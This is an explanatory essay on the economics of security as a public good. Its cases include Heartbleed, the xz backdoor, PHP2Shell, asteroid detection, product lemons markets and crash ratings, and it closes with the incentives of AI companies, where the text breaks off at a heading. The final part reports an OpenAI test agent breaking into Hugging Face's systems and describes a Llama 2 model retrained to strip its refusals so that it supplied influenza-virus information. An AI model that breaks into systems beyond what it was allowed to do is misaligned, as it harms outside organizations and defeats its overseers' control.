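OpenSSL is free software that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in it, which they named Heartbleed. The flaw let an outsider read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include passwords or the server's secret keys. The faulty code had been public for two years, but neither the OpenSSL team nor the multinational companies and government agencies that relied on the software had reported the problem.

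The OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised money for the project, received about $2,000 a year in donations. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) reports that it also earned money from support contracts and consulting, though never more than $1 million a year. ACM Queue calculates that $2,000 buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, to cover more than half a million lines of code. Only one member of the team, Stephen Henson, had no other full-time job.

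The donations were tiny, but the rest of the income better explains why nobody caught the flaw. Customers usually paid for a particular feature or government certification they wanted, and almost none paid for reviews of old code, which would have benefited everyone. The foundation also had about $100,000 in signed contracts, at $250 an hour, that nobody was free to carry out. A sudden gift in early 2014 would therefore have paid for little extra review, though steady salaries offered some years earlier might have paid for a good deal.

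In the week after the news broke, roughly 200 people donated a total of about $9,000, mostly in amounts of $5 or $10. Then 13 large corporate users, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all, according to Ars Technica. The money went into a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative, run by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. By 2015 the commitments had reached about $5.5 million, eWeek reported.

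The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, one of whom was Henson, as the Linux Foundation announced. Steve Marquess, the OpenSSL foundation's president, had asked for at least six full-time people. The fund also made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

Each of the 13 companies could still have let the other 12 pay. But the group was small, everyone could see who had signed, and $100,000 was trivial to companies of that size. Like the bank in the example, each company probably stood to lose more than its own contribution. Most of them could have made the same calculation in 2013, but users find it hard to judge the security of software until it fails.

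### Log4j and the xz backdoor

The new fund's first grants went to OpenSSL, the remote login program OpenSSH and the protocol that keeps computer clocks in agreement. The next emergency, in December 2021, involved a different project, Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. A flaw in it let an attacker take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text, for instance by typing that text into a login form. Volunteers maintained Log4j, and many companies did not know that their products contained it. A US government review board warned in 2022 that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer.

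In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and its partners presented a plan to spend about $150 million over two years on open-source security. A few large companies pledged an initial $30 million, several times the sum raised after Heartbleed. But the money had again come in response to a disaster, and there are far more components in wide use than any fund can support.

The 2024 attack on xz, a set of file compression programs included in many versions of the Linux operating system, targeted the one unpaid person who maintained it. That maintainer had written publicly about having limited time and mental health problems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began offering useful contributions in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 added a backdoor, hidden code that would have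 let its author into affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. The altered versions had not yet reached most users.

This is a clear weakest-link case, because an attacker who could not easily get into OpenSSH directly went through a small component that some systems loaded alongside it. Money might have helped by paying for a second maintainer with a verified identity. That would not have been a complete defence, because a patient attacker could also apply for the paid job. But a maintainer who already has enough help can more easily turn down an offer of help from a stranger.

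### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency repairs for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that were more than a decade old. The release set off mass patching worldwide, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024 but could not find a way to exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks. Website owners largely averted mass break-ins.

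The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, admitted that it had known about one of the flaws for two years. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a core developer noticed it while fixing another problem found by PHP's first outside security audit. The team drafted several fixes, but one would have broken existing programs, another would have made servers easier to knock offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of third-party add-ons. The small team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled for months. The Foundation blamed the security team's "decision process and its lack of resources".

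More money would have helped with only one of those two causes, but resources were short. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Germany alone funded the audit, which its Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that "budget constraints" limited which parts of the code the audit covered.

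Small donors do contribute. Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page lists roughly 800 backers in a tier starting at $5 a month and about 70 supporters in one starting at $100. If they all still paid the minimum, they would contribute about $11,000 a month, which might pay for one senior engineer. Companies and grants have to supply the rest. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security across many projects. The PHP Foundation (2026) received enough to pay for one full-time security engineer for six months and some related work. After a month, the engineer wrote in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) that they had so far had little time to help with PHP itself.

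A rough calculation with invented round numbers suggests that this is too little. Suppose the emergency required one extra hour of work at each of a million organizations, at $50 an hour, for a total of $50 million. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year would then be worth hiring if that lowered the yearly chance of such an emergency by 0.4 percentage points. An ordinary repair in 2024 would have gone out with a routine update and avoided most of the rush.

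PHP Architect's *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* gives a more favourable reading of the same events, presenting the Foundation's funding as the reason PHP was ready for the emergency. The Foundation did coordinate a worldwide release, and brought it forward by a day when word leaked. It seems that the existing money achieved a lot and that some more would have too.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

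If an AI system can do the $1 million audit in the opening example for $20,000, any one of the 1,000 firms gains by buying it alone, so nobody needs to organize a collection. Finding flaws is then no longer an underfunded public good, at least for software with a few large users. Whoever maintains the software still bears the cost of repairing the flaws.

So far AI seems to have helped more with finding flaws than with fixing them, although nobody has measured the two side by side. When the PHP Foundation announced its grant, it said that AI tools were speeding up the discovery of real flaws but also flooding maintainers with poor reports that hide the real ones. Someone has to spend time reading all these reports. Reviewing proposed changes takes time too, which is why Robertson (2026), in *Who pays for the next pull request review?*, urges companies to set aside part of their open-source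 budgets for it.

AI can also write repairs, but that would not have solved the PHP team's problem in 2024. The team already had several possible repairs and struggled to choose between them. AI might have helped by testing each one against thousands of add-ons to see what broke, so the gap may shrink as maintainers get such tools and the time to use them.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that part of the gap will last because attackers can adapt at once to any defence, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that is safe to install on systems that must keep running. In Varian's simple model of the consequences, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. A defender with the lower ratio spends just enough to keep the attacker from trying, but one with the higher ratio has to spend as much as possible merely to limit the damage. A tool that halves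 both sides' costs doesn't change which side has the lower ratio, but one that helps attackers more can make a cheap defence very expensive.

A published repair also does nothing until people install it, and Tom's Hardware considers the many websites running old, unsupported versions of PHP a deeper problem than the Foundation's staffing. Free riding takes another form here, because owners can rely on other people's protection. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, modelled computers that infect one another. In their model, when protection is strong, each owner who buys it makes the network safer for everyone else, which weakens the next owner's reason to buy, so too few end up protected.

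Bono expects a similar shortage of shared information about attacks. A company that detects a new kind of intrusion can warn others, but it gains little by doing so. It gains more from private defences that send the attacker to a different victim, without reducing the total number of victims. Companies would therefore spend too much on their own defences and too little on warning each other. Bono presents this as an economic argument that goes beyond what the formal model proves.

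### Why one government was enough for asteroids

Asteroid detection looks even harder to fund than software, because everyone on Earth can benefit from it without paying. The B612 Foundation, a non-profit founded by scientists and former astronauts, tried to fund it with donations. In 2012 it announced Sentinel, a private space telescope that would find asteroids by their heat and cost about $450 million. Donors gave only a small fraction of that. NASA had agreed to help with communications and data, but ended the agreement in 2015 after B612 missed its deadlines. B612 gave up on Sentinel in 2017. Someone who donated $1 million would have received less than a billionth of the protection. Museums face the same problem, but they can reward donors with public recognition, such as by naming a wing after them.

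The US government had been paying for the search all along. In the 1990s Congress pressed NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, which could cause destruction worldwide. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) quotes a National Academy of Sciences report, according to which NASA was close to this goal and the United States was then the only country with an active government search. NASA reached the goal soon afterwards.

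*Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, 2015) applies Hirshleifer's categories of public goods to asteroid defence. Asteroid defence is a best-shot good, since one successful interception protects everyone. Detection is similar, because once one observatory has worked out an asteroid's orbit, nobody else needs to repeat the work. A rich country has a lot to lose and can afford to pay alone, so it might do so. Econ Focus also mentions that free riding could be worse for such goods, as it was in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments. The outcome depends on whether one player has enough at stake.

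The United States probably gains enough from detecting asteroids to pay for it without help from other countries. NASA's next asteroid telescope, NEO Surveyor, has a budget of $1.2 billion. US agencies value each expected death avoided at $11.8 million, so the telescope is worth its cost if it saves about 100 American lives in expectation. A 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing an impact that would kill a million Americans would be enough. It is uncertain whether the odds are that good, and the telescope only helps if someone can deflect the asteroid or evacuate the area. Congress could also fund the telescope through taxes, which B612 could not, so no American could free ride on the others.

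A country that pays alone still tends to pay too little or too late. Americans are about 4 percent of the people the telescope will protect, and a budget office that counts only the benefit to Americans ignores everyone else. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. By the deadline, NASA had found fewer than half of them. In 2022 the White House proposed cutting NEO Surveyor's next yearly budget from an expected $170 million to $40 million to pay for other missions, and the planned launch moved from 2026 to 2028. That December NASA committed to a launch by June 2028. In 2025 it hired SpaceX to launch the telescope for about $100 million, no earlier than September 2027.

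Marginal Revolution argued in 2009 that the lifetime risk of dying from an asteroid was about the same as the risk of dying in an airliner crash, yet societies spent far less on preventing it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it omits what more spending would achieve. Asteroid surveys are also cheaper than most protection in one respect, because they can be finished. Asteroids don't adapt to avoid detection, and an orbit calculated this year will remain useful for decades. Software security has to be renewed because programmers keep changing their code and attackers keep changing their methods, so a government that bought one audit of PHP in 2024 would have to keep buying more.

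### Matching donations by a formula

Taxation solves the free-rider problem but leaves officials to decide which projects deserve the money. In 2018 Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a method called quadratic funding, which lets small donors decide how to distribute a large donor's money. The formula takes the square root of each donation to a project, adds up the roots and squares the total:

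project's funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations, and a matching fund pays the difference between the formula's result and the total donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets (√100)² = $100 and no match. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets 100² = $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. The formula gives many small donations a much larger match because they are evidence that a project benefits many people.

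Under quadratic funding, if each of the 1,000 firms gives $1, the audit receives 1,000² dollars, which is the $1 million it needs. If one firm keeps its dollar, the total falls to 999², or $998,001. Each firm's dollar therefore brings in about $2,000, which nearly removes the temptation to free ride. But somebody else has to provide the other $999,000, because quadratic funding only allocates money that a government, company or philanthropist has already decided to give. When the matching fund is too small to pay the full amounts, as it usually is, its managers scale down the matches, which weakens the incentive.

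Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software and other projects, has run matching rounds since 2019 and distributed tens of millions of dollars, much of it to projects connected with Ethereum. This shows that the method can work at scale, but not that it leads to better choices than a committee of experts would make. Donors can also cheat. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake identities turns it into $10,000, so organizers have to check that donors are real and independent.

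Even honest donors can direct the money badly. Buterin reports in *d/acc* that critics call quadratic funding a popularity contest in which projects spend much of their effort on campaigning. Donations go to programs that people use directly, while the components those programs depend on get nothing. This is a serious fault for protective technology. Few people had heard of OpenSSL before Heartbleed, or of xz before 2024, so a public vote would probably have passed over both. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, instead had a smaller group of experts reward projects for past work. Buterin thinks this reduced the popularity problem but gave more weight to personal ties with the experts.

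Buterin's own answer is deep funding. It starts from the finding that people judge large questions badly. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. So in deep funding, jurors judge which of two components contributed more to a third project, and by how much, rather than what a project is worth to humanity. Their answers form a map of which projects depend on which, and money given to a visible program flows to the components it depends on. The map has far too many links for people to judge, so competing AI models fill them in. Jurors examine a small random sample, and the system combines the models in whatever way best fits the jurors' answers.

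Under such a system, OpenSSL could have received a share of the money given to every program that relied on it, without campaigning for it. Early trials covered the software beneath Ethereum, where the connections are unusually well documented and a donor was already willing to pay. It may be harder to persuade banks and hospitals to fund the system. The map also measures how much a component has contributed, not how much good another dollar would do. A small library that is finished and well tested may need very little money, even if half the internet depends on it, while a less important one with a single exhausted maintainer may urgently need to fund a second maintainer.

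## Safety that buyers cannot see

A company that charges for its software avoids OpenSSL's problem, because people who don't pay don't get the product. But it can still lose money on security if its customers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one.

The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. In the computer scientist Ross Anderson's version, from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), owners offer 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the owners know which are which. Buyers with an even chance of getting either will pay about $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad ones remain, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

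Manufacturers may be unable to recover the cost of security that buyers cannot see. Suppose a secure router costs $90 to make and is worth $110 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $50 and is worth $60. If half the routers on sale are secure and nobody can tell which, buyers will pay at most the average value, $85. At that price, the secure maker loses $5 on each router and the insecure maker earns $35. When the secure makers stop selling routers, the price falls to $60. The extra security would have cost $40 and been worth $50 to the buyer, but no company could charge enough to cover its cost.

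If more than 60 percent of the routers were secure, buyers would pay over $90 and the makers of secure routers would cover their costs. This probably wouldn't last, because manufacturers, unlike the owner of a used car, choose the quality of what they sell, and any of them could save $40 a router by leaving out the security.

The market works much better if sellers can prove their products' quality cheaply. The best maker publishes its test results, the next best follows so that buyers won't take it for one of the worst, and eventually buyers assume that any maker without published results has something to hide. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. Cars have tests that come close to this ideal, but software mostly lacks them.

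### Lemons in computer security

Anderson used the lemons model to explain a common complaint among security engineers, that bad products drive out good ones. He added that being early often matters more than being secure. A widely used program attracts more users and developers, so it can be rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

In *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) found much the same problem 24 years later. Even the head of security at a large company has no easy way to tell whether a product is secure, so buyers choose on price and makers leave out features that nobody will pay for. They treat hidden quality as one of four market failures, alongside public goods, market power and harm to outsiders. They admit that the literature on these failures consists mostly of anecdotes and examples.

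*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, objected that the lemons model assumes informed sellers, whereas sellers of security know as little as their customers. It cited a survey in which nearly all companies rated their own defences as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. That survey is better evidence about buyers than about sellers. Heartbleed supports the objection more directly, since OpenSSL's own team didn't know about the flaw. When sellers don't know how secure their products are, requiring them to disclose what they know won't be enough, and somebody has to pay for testing.

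### Did safety sell in 1956?

Car makers long said that "safety doesn't sell", and their usual evidence was Ford's 1956 range. Researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars with seat belts to 81 similar cars without them, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent. For 1956 it made stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel standard, and offered belts and dashboard padding as options. *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety.

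Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and by late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline* attributes the best-known verdict to Henry Ford II: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." (Robert McNamara ran the Ford division.) *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, from The Henry Ford museum, also says the campaign did not increase sales.

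The sales figures don't show a disaster for Ford. Ronan reports that Ford's factory sales of cars fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, while the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, and General Motors (GM), which owned Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8 percent.

Ford said that 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, while 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year and 25 percent an automatic transmission. The comparison probably overstates demand for the safety options, since it came from a Ford press release and padding and belts together cost only $25. Another count in Ronan puts belts at about 11 percent, and Curbside Classic reports 20 percent. Supply may have limited belt orders, since Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month.

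*1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, finds little evidence that Ford's 1956 safety campaign drove customers away, but concludes that most of them "tuned out". It also disputes the common claim that Ford dropped the safety features after one year. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts* lists several theories about why the advertising stopped, including pressure from GM executives, disappointing sales and more exciting products to promote. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, so nobody can separate the effect of the campaign from that of styling. Even so, a substantial minority of buyers would pay for safety when a large company explained it to them.

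Seat belts were sold in a market for lemons, where shoppers couldn't tell good belts from bad by looking. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing group, tested 39 brands and found that two-thirds failed minimum standards, including some offered as options on Chevrolets and Packards. Buckles broke and stitching tore. The United States had no official standard for car belts at the time.

### Resistance to belts and air bags

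GM did a good deal to keep safety out of buyers' sight. It refused to help pay for Cornell's crash research, to which Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000. The industry's trade association, which Ronan describes as dominated by GM, opposed an early effort to write a belt standard. A committee chaired by GM's safety engineer concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that it would be unethical to recommend them. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and it never came out. One explanation in Ronan is that GM thought talk of crashes made driving less appealing and hurt sales for everyone. That would give a dominant company a reason to stop its rivals from competing on safety.

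Ronan estimates that the ten-year delay in adopting seat belts led to 200,000 deaths. That estimate is surely too high, because it assumes everyone would have worn them. Belts were common by 1981, but Arnould and Grabowski (1981) report in *Auto Safety Regulation* that fewer than 20 percent of people in cars used them.

US regulators responded with a rule requiring automatic belts or air bags, which protect passengers without any action on their part, from 1982. Car makers fought the rule, and the Reagan administration withdrew it in 1981. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the government had not justified the withdrawal, and a revised version took effect later in the decade. By then buyers had become more interested. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that makers offered air bags because customers would pay for them, and that customers would pay more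 as they heard about real crashes from friends and the news. It concludes that the market worked efficiently. That understates the rule's role, since makers already had to install some kind of automatic protection. Demand may better explain why they chose air bags over automatic belts.

### What crash ratings changed

*Vehicle safety* (Carlin, 1968), a RAND Corporation study, blamed public apathy about car safety largely on poor information and proposed improving it. Two US organizations now publish safety ratings. The government's highway safety agency gives cars up to five stars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurers set up, names the best performers Top Safety Picks.

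The effect of such an award on sales is hard to measure because safer cars may also be better in other ways. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, got around this by using the IIHS's almost yearly changes to its criteria. For example, one crash test didn't count towards the award in 2018, but in 2019 a car needed at least an "acceptable" result in it. A car could therefore gain or lose the award without any change in how well it protected people. Using Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019 and holding test results constant, they found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent. Some of this increase probably came from dealers advertising the award.

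A survey of dealers supports the same conclusion. In May 2013 the IIHS published results from a new frontal crash test. The Subaru Forester was the only small SUV rated good, and the Jeep Patriot did poorly. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* reports that dealers who shared their figures sold 14 percent more Foresters and 2 percent fewer Patriots in the following week. This is much weaker evidence than the Texas study because it covers only one week and only dealers willing to report their sales.

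Buyers seem to use only the simplest information. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) used US car sales from 2013 to 2017 and found that buyers responded to the safety badge and ignored the detailed scores behind it. The badge can mislead because a car that barely passes every test gets it, while a car that fails one test does not, even if it does superbly on most of the others. In the paper's simulation, replacing the badge with a precise safety score would cut deaths by 7.4 percent, or about 1,850 a year, if designs and prices stayed the same. If carmakers adjusted their prices, the reduction would be 5.2 percent.

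Ratings also put pressure on designers. When Europe's programme, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997, car makers complained that its criteria were too strict for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months. Australia and New Zealand aligned their ratings with Europe's in 1999. Paine reports that the share of models there that had five stars rose from zero in 2002 to an estimated 75 percent in 2014, although new technology and new laws probably also contributed.

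Cars with more stars are safer on the road, but simple comparisons exaggerate the difference. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall studied Swedish collisions between two cars and found that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30 percent safer than those with two stars or no rating. Liu and colleagues argue that even two-car comparisons are distorted because careful drivers tend to choose safer cars. In their American data, driving habits alone made people who chose cars with a safety badge about 22 percent less likely to die.

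### Why software is harder to rate

A crash test is useful because the laboratory can repeat it and the result stays true. In the IIHS side test that Liu and colleagues describe, a 1,500-kilogram barrier hits a parked car at 50 kilometres an hour, and engineers measure how far the side pillar moves towards the driver's seat. Other cars of that model will perform about the same next year. Car makers sometimes design for the test. After the IIHS began testing the driver's front corner in 2012, some strengthened only that side, so the IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. But real crashes hit the weak corner only by chance, whereas people attacking software study test results and target the weak points.

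Anderson shows how little assurance testing gives that software is secure. In his example, a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1 percent, and so has probably missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10 percent, but finding that many would take 100 million hours.) The defender does better if one change removes a whole class of flaws, or if the critical part of the program is small enough to check completely. AI makes testing cheaper for attackers as well as defenders.

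Who pays the tester also matters. The IIHS is funded by insurers, who lose money when cars protect people badly. In an early US government scheme for rating computer security, the government tested products that it would use itself. A later international scheme, the Common Criteria, had sellers pay for their own evaluations, which encouraged them to shop around for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found that the scheme worked satisfactorily in none of them.

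Some security features are easy to check, such as whether a device comes with a default password and how long its maker promises updates. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices, and Healey and colleagues note that changing the default passwords might have protected them. A label could honestly list these basic features, as long as buyers don't take it as proof that nobody can break in.

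### Labels and liability in 2026

The Cyber Trust Mark, the voluntary US label for wireless home devices, has barely started. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the rules in 2024 but paused the scheme in June 2025 over the Chinese ties of its lead administrator, UL Solutions. The company stepped down that December, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former White House adviser, had argued that the FCC could simply require UL to test equipment outside China, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026).

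The FCC named a replacement in April 2026, in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). In August it conditionally approved two more companies to run the label, but they can't grant it until they are accredited, and the FCC still had to set up an accreditation programme (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026). Because no labelled products were on sale, the label's effect on buyers could not be measured.

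Since April 2024, British law has banned standard default passwords on connected consumer devices and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and requires basic security in nearly all connected products. In the router example, banning insecure routers would let buyers pay $110 for a router without having to judge its security themselves. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have until 11 September 2026 to start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting and until 11 December 2027 to meet the main security requirements. It is too early to say whether the Act makes products safer. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, so the Act's effect will depend heavily on how often regulators check those products.

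Another approach is to make sellers liable when their products fail. Anderson's survey of cash machine fraud suggests that this can work. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, apparently because they spent the money more carefully. The countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is not conclusive.

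Software companies mostly avoid liability by having users waive it in the terms of service, as Healey and colleagues point out. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software in products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not a company's lost business, so it would not compensate a factory that had to close for a week after an attack.

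### Perhaps buyers don't want to pay

People may understand the risk and decide that more safety isn't worth the price. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, points out that some people reasonably buy less safety than others, which is not a market failure if they know the risks and bear the full consequences. In the 1970s the economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen, using a value of $200,000 per life, estimated that wearing a lap belt was worth only about $10 a year to a driver, which might be less than the value of the time spent buckling it. The US transport department's 2021 figure of $11.8 million per life is almost 60 times higher, far more than inflation can explain, and would make the belt well worth the trouble.

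The Texas study is strong evidence that this explanation is incomplete. An award that depended on a change in the rules raised sales by about 11 percent. If buyers had already known how safe each car was and decided how much they cared, sales would have stayed the same. Many buyers apparently want more safety than they can recognize without help. The study doesn't show that they would pay the full cost of every worthwhile improvement, though, and some people put price first. In India, car sales kept growing in 2016 even though several popular models had received zero stars, as Modi reported in *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test*.

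A lack of information also can't explain why so many people left their seat belts unfastened, when the belts were already in the car and cost nothing to use. Savage attributes such choices partly to overconfidence, since most drivers think they are safer than average and every uneventful trip seems to confirm it. For overconfident drivers, a requirement such as the air bag rule may do more good than a safety rating.

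Nobody can yet run the Texas test on routers, because it would require a security label that people trust. Without one, it is unclear whether buyers of insecure devices don't care about security or can't recognize it.

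## When the harm falls on others: research on AI safety

Someone who buys an insecure router suffers at least part of the damage when a hacker gets in, so better information gives buyers a reason to pay for security. But accidents with AI can hurt people who didn't buy it. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, to notice when they don't, and to stop people from using them to do harm.

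Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. But it can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they could cause more harm than they could pay for.

### A company that cannot pay for the harm

Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. The company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million a year, or two cents for each dollar of expected harm.

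Suppose a precaution costs $80 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. It would spare other people $2.5 billion a year in expected harm but lower the company's expected liability by only $50 million. A company that cared only about profit would not take it.

Shavell (1986) worked this out in general in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If x is the amount spent on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and ℓ the harm, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral company whose assets, y, are smaller than the harm will instead minimize x + p(x)y. The smaller its assets, the less care it takes, and if they are below a certain level, it takes none.

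The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was less careful than the law requires, and Shavell shows that this gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take precautions. If the law required the $80 million precaution, the company would comply, because doing so would remove its entire $100 million of expected liability. But it would refuse a required precaution that cost $120 million, even if that precaution would save others $2.5 billion.

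Judgment-proof companies also take on too many dangerous projects. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Some companies seem to exploit the problem. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that when an input was dangerous to make, large firms tended to buy it from small firms with few assets.

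The leading AI developers are large companies. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In the example, a company worth $1 trillion would face $1 billion of the $5 billion in expected harm. But much of an AI company's value comes from the profits that investors expect, and those expectations might collapse after a disaster, just when the victims sued. Managers also have personal reasons to be careful, since they and their families could be among the victims, but the harm to them would be a tiny part of the total.

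### How competition raises the price of caution

Testing delays a model's release, and a company can lose customers to rivals during the delay. By mid-May 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI and was earning revenue at a rate of $44 billion a year, according to S&P Global (2026). Suppose a company of that size delays a new model by three months to test it. Most customers would wait if they had no alternative. But if 5 percent of its business went to a rival for a year, the company would lose $2.2 billion in revenue, far more than the $50 million it would save in expected liability by halving the risk.

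Most of that $2.2 billion is not a loss to society, because the rival gains the customers. Competition therefore makes caution cost the company much more than it costs society as a whole. It can also make caution less effective, because the total danger may hardly fall if the customers move to a rival's less thoroughly tested model.

If every developer had to run the same tests, none would lose customers by testing. The developers could agree to this among themselves, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, and a developer that never signed could take business from those that did. A law removes the temptation, but only for companies subject to it.

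Nielsen expects that the fastest-growing AI companies will dominate in the long run, and that they will support safety work that helps them grow and suppress work that slows them down, whatever their founders intended. Anthropic is a partial test, since former OpenAI staff founded it with a strong emphasis on safety. Its success shows that such an emphasis need not ruin a company. But S&P Global attributes its rise to products for businesses, such as coding tools, and those customers have their own reasons to want a model that reliably follows instructions. Anthropic's success is therefore only weak evidence that a company can thrive while taking precautions its customers won't pay for.

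### Safety that customers buy and safety that nobody buys

Nielsen distinguishes safety that markets supply from safety that goes against a company's short-term interest. Two well-known training methods belong largely to the first kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Both methods make models less likely to produce abuse or ignore instructions, which makes the models easier to sell. Nielsen compares making a model follow its user's intentions to giving a car a working steering wheel.

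An AI system that reliably does what its user wants doesn't protect other people from a user who wants to harm them. Nielsen describes an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group with Llama 2, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) Meta had released for anyone to download. Participants tried to learn how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version mostly refused to help, but a version retrained to remove the refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information. They might have found it elsewhere with more effort, and nobody made a virus. But the experiment shows that one person can undo the safety training a developer paid for, and the possible victims are not customers of either one.

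Keeping a model's weights secret helps, though perhaps not for long. Nielsen points out that GPT-3 was a huge and very expensive model in 2020, but four years later many freely available models were far better. A dangerous ability that only one careful company has today may be available to many careless ones in a few years. So some of the protection has to come from outside AI, such as from better vaccines or more secure software.

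People inside the industry have come to a similar view. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience work, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on making AI systems do what people intend. Zaremba now sees this as only one part of the problem. The foundation plans to fund protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and computer security for organizations that can't afford to keep up.

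### When safety research speeds up AI

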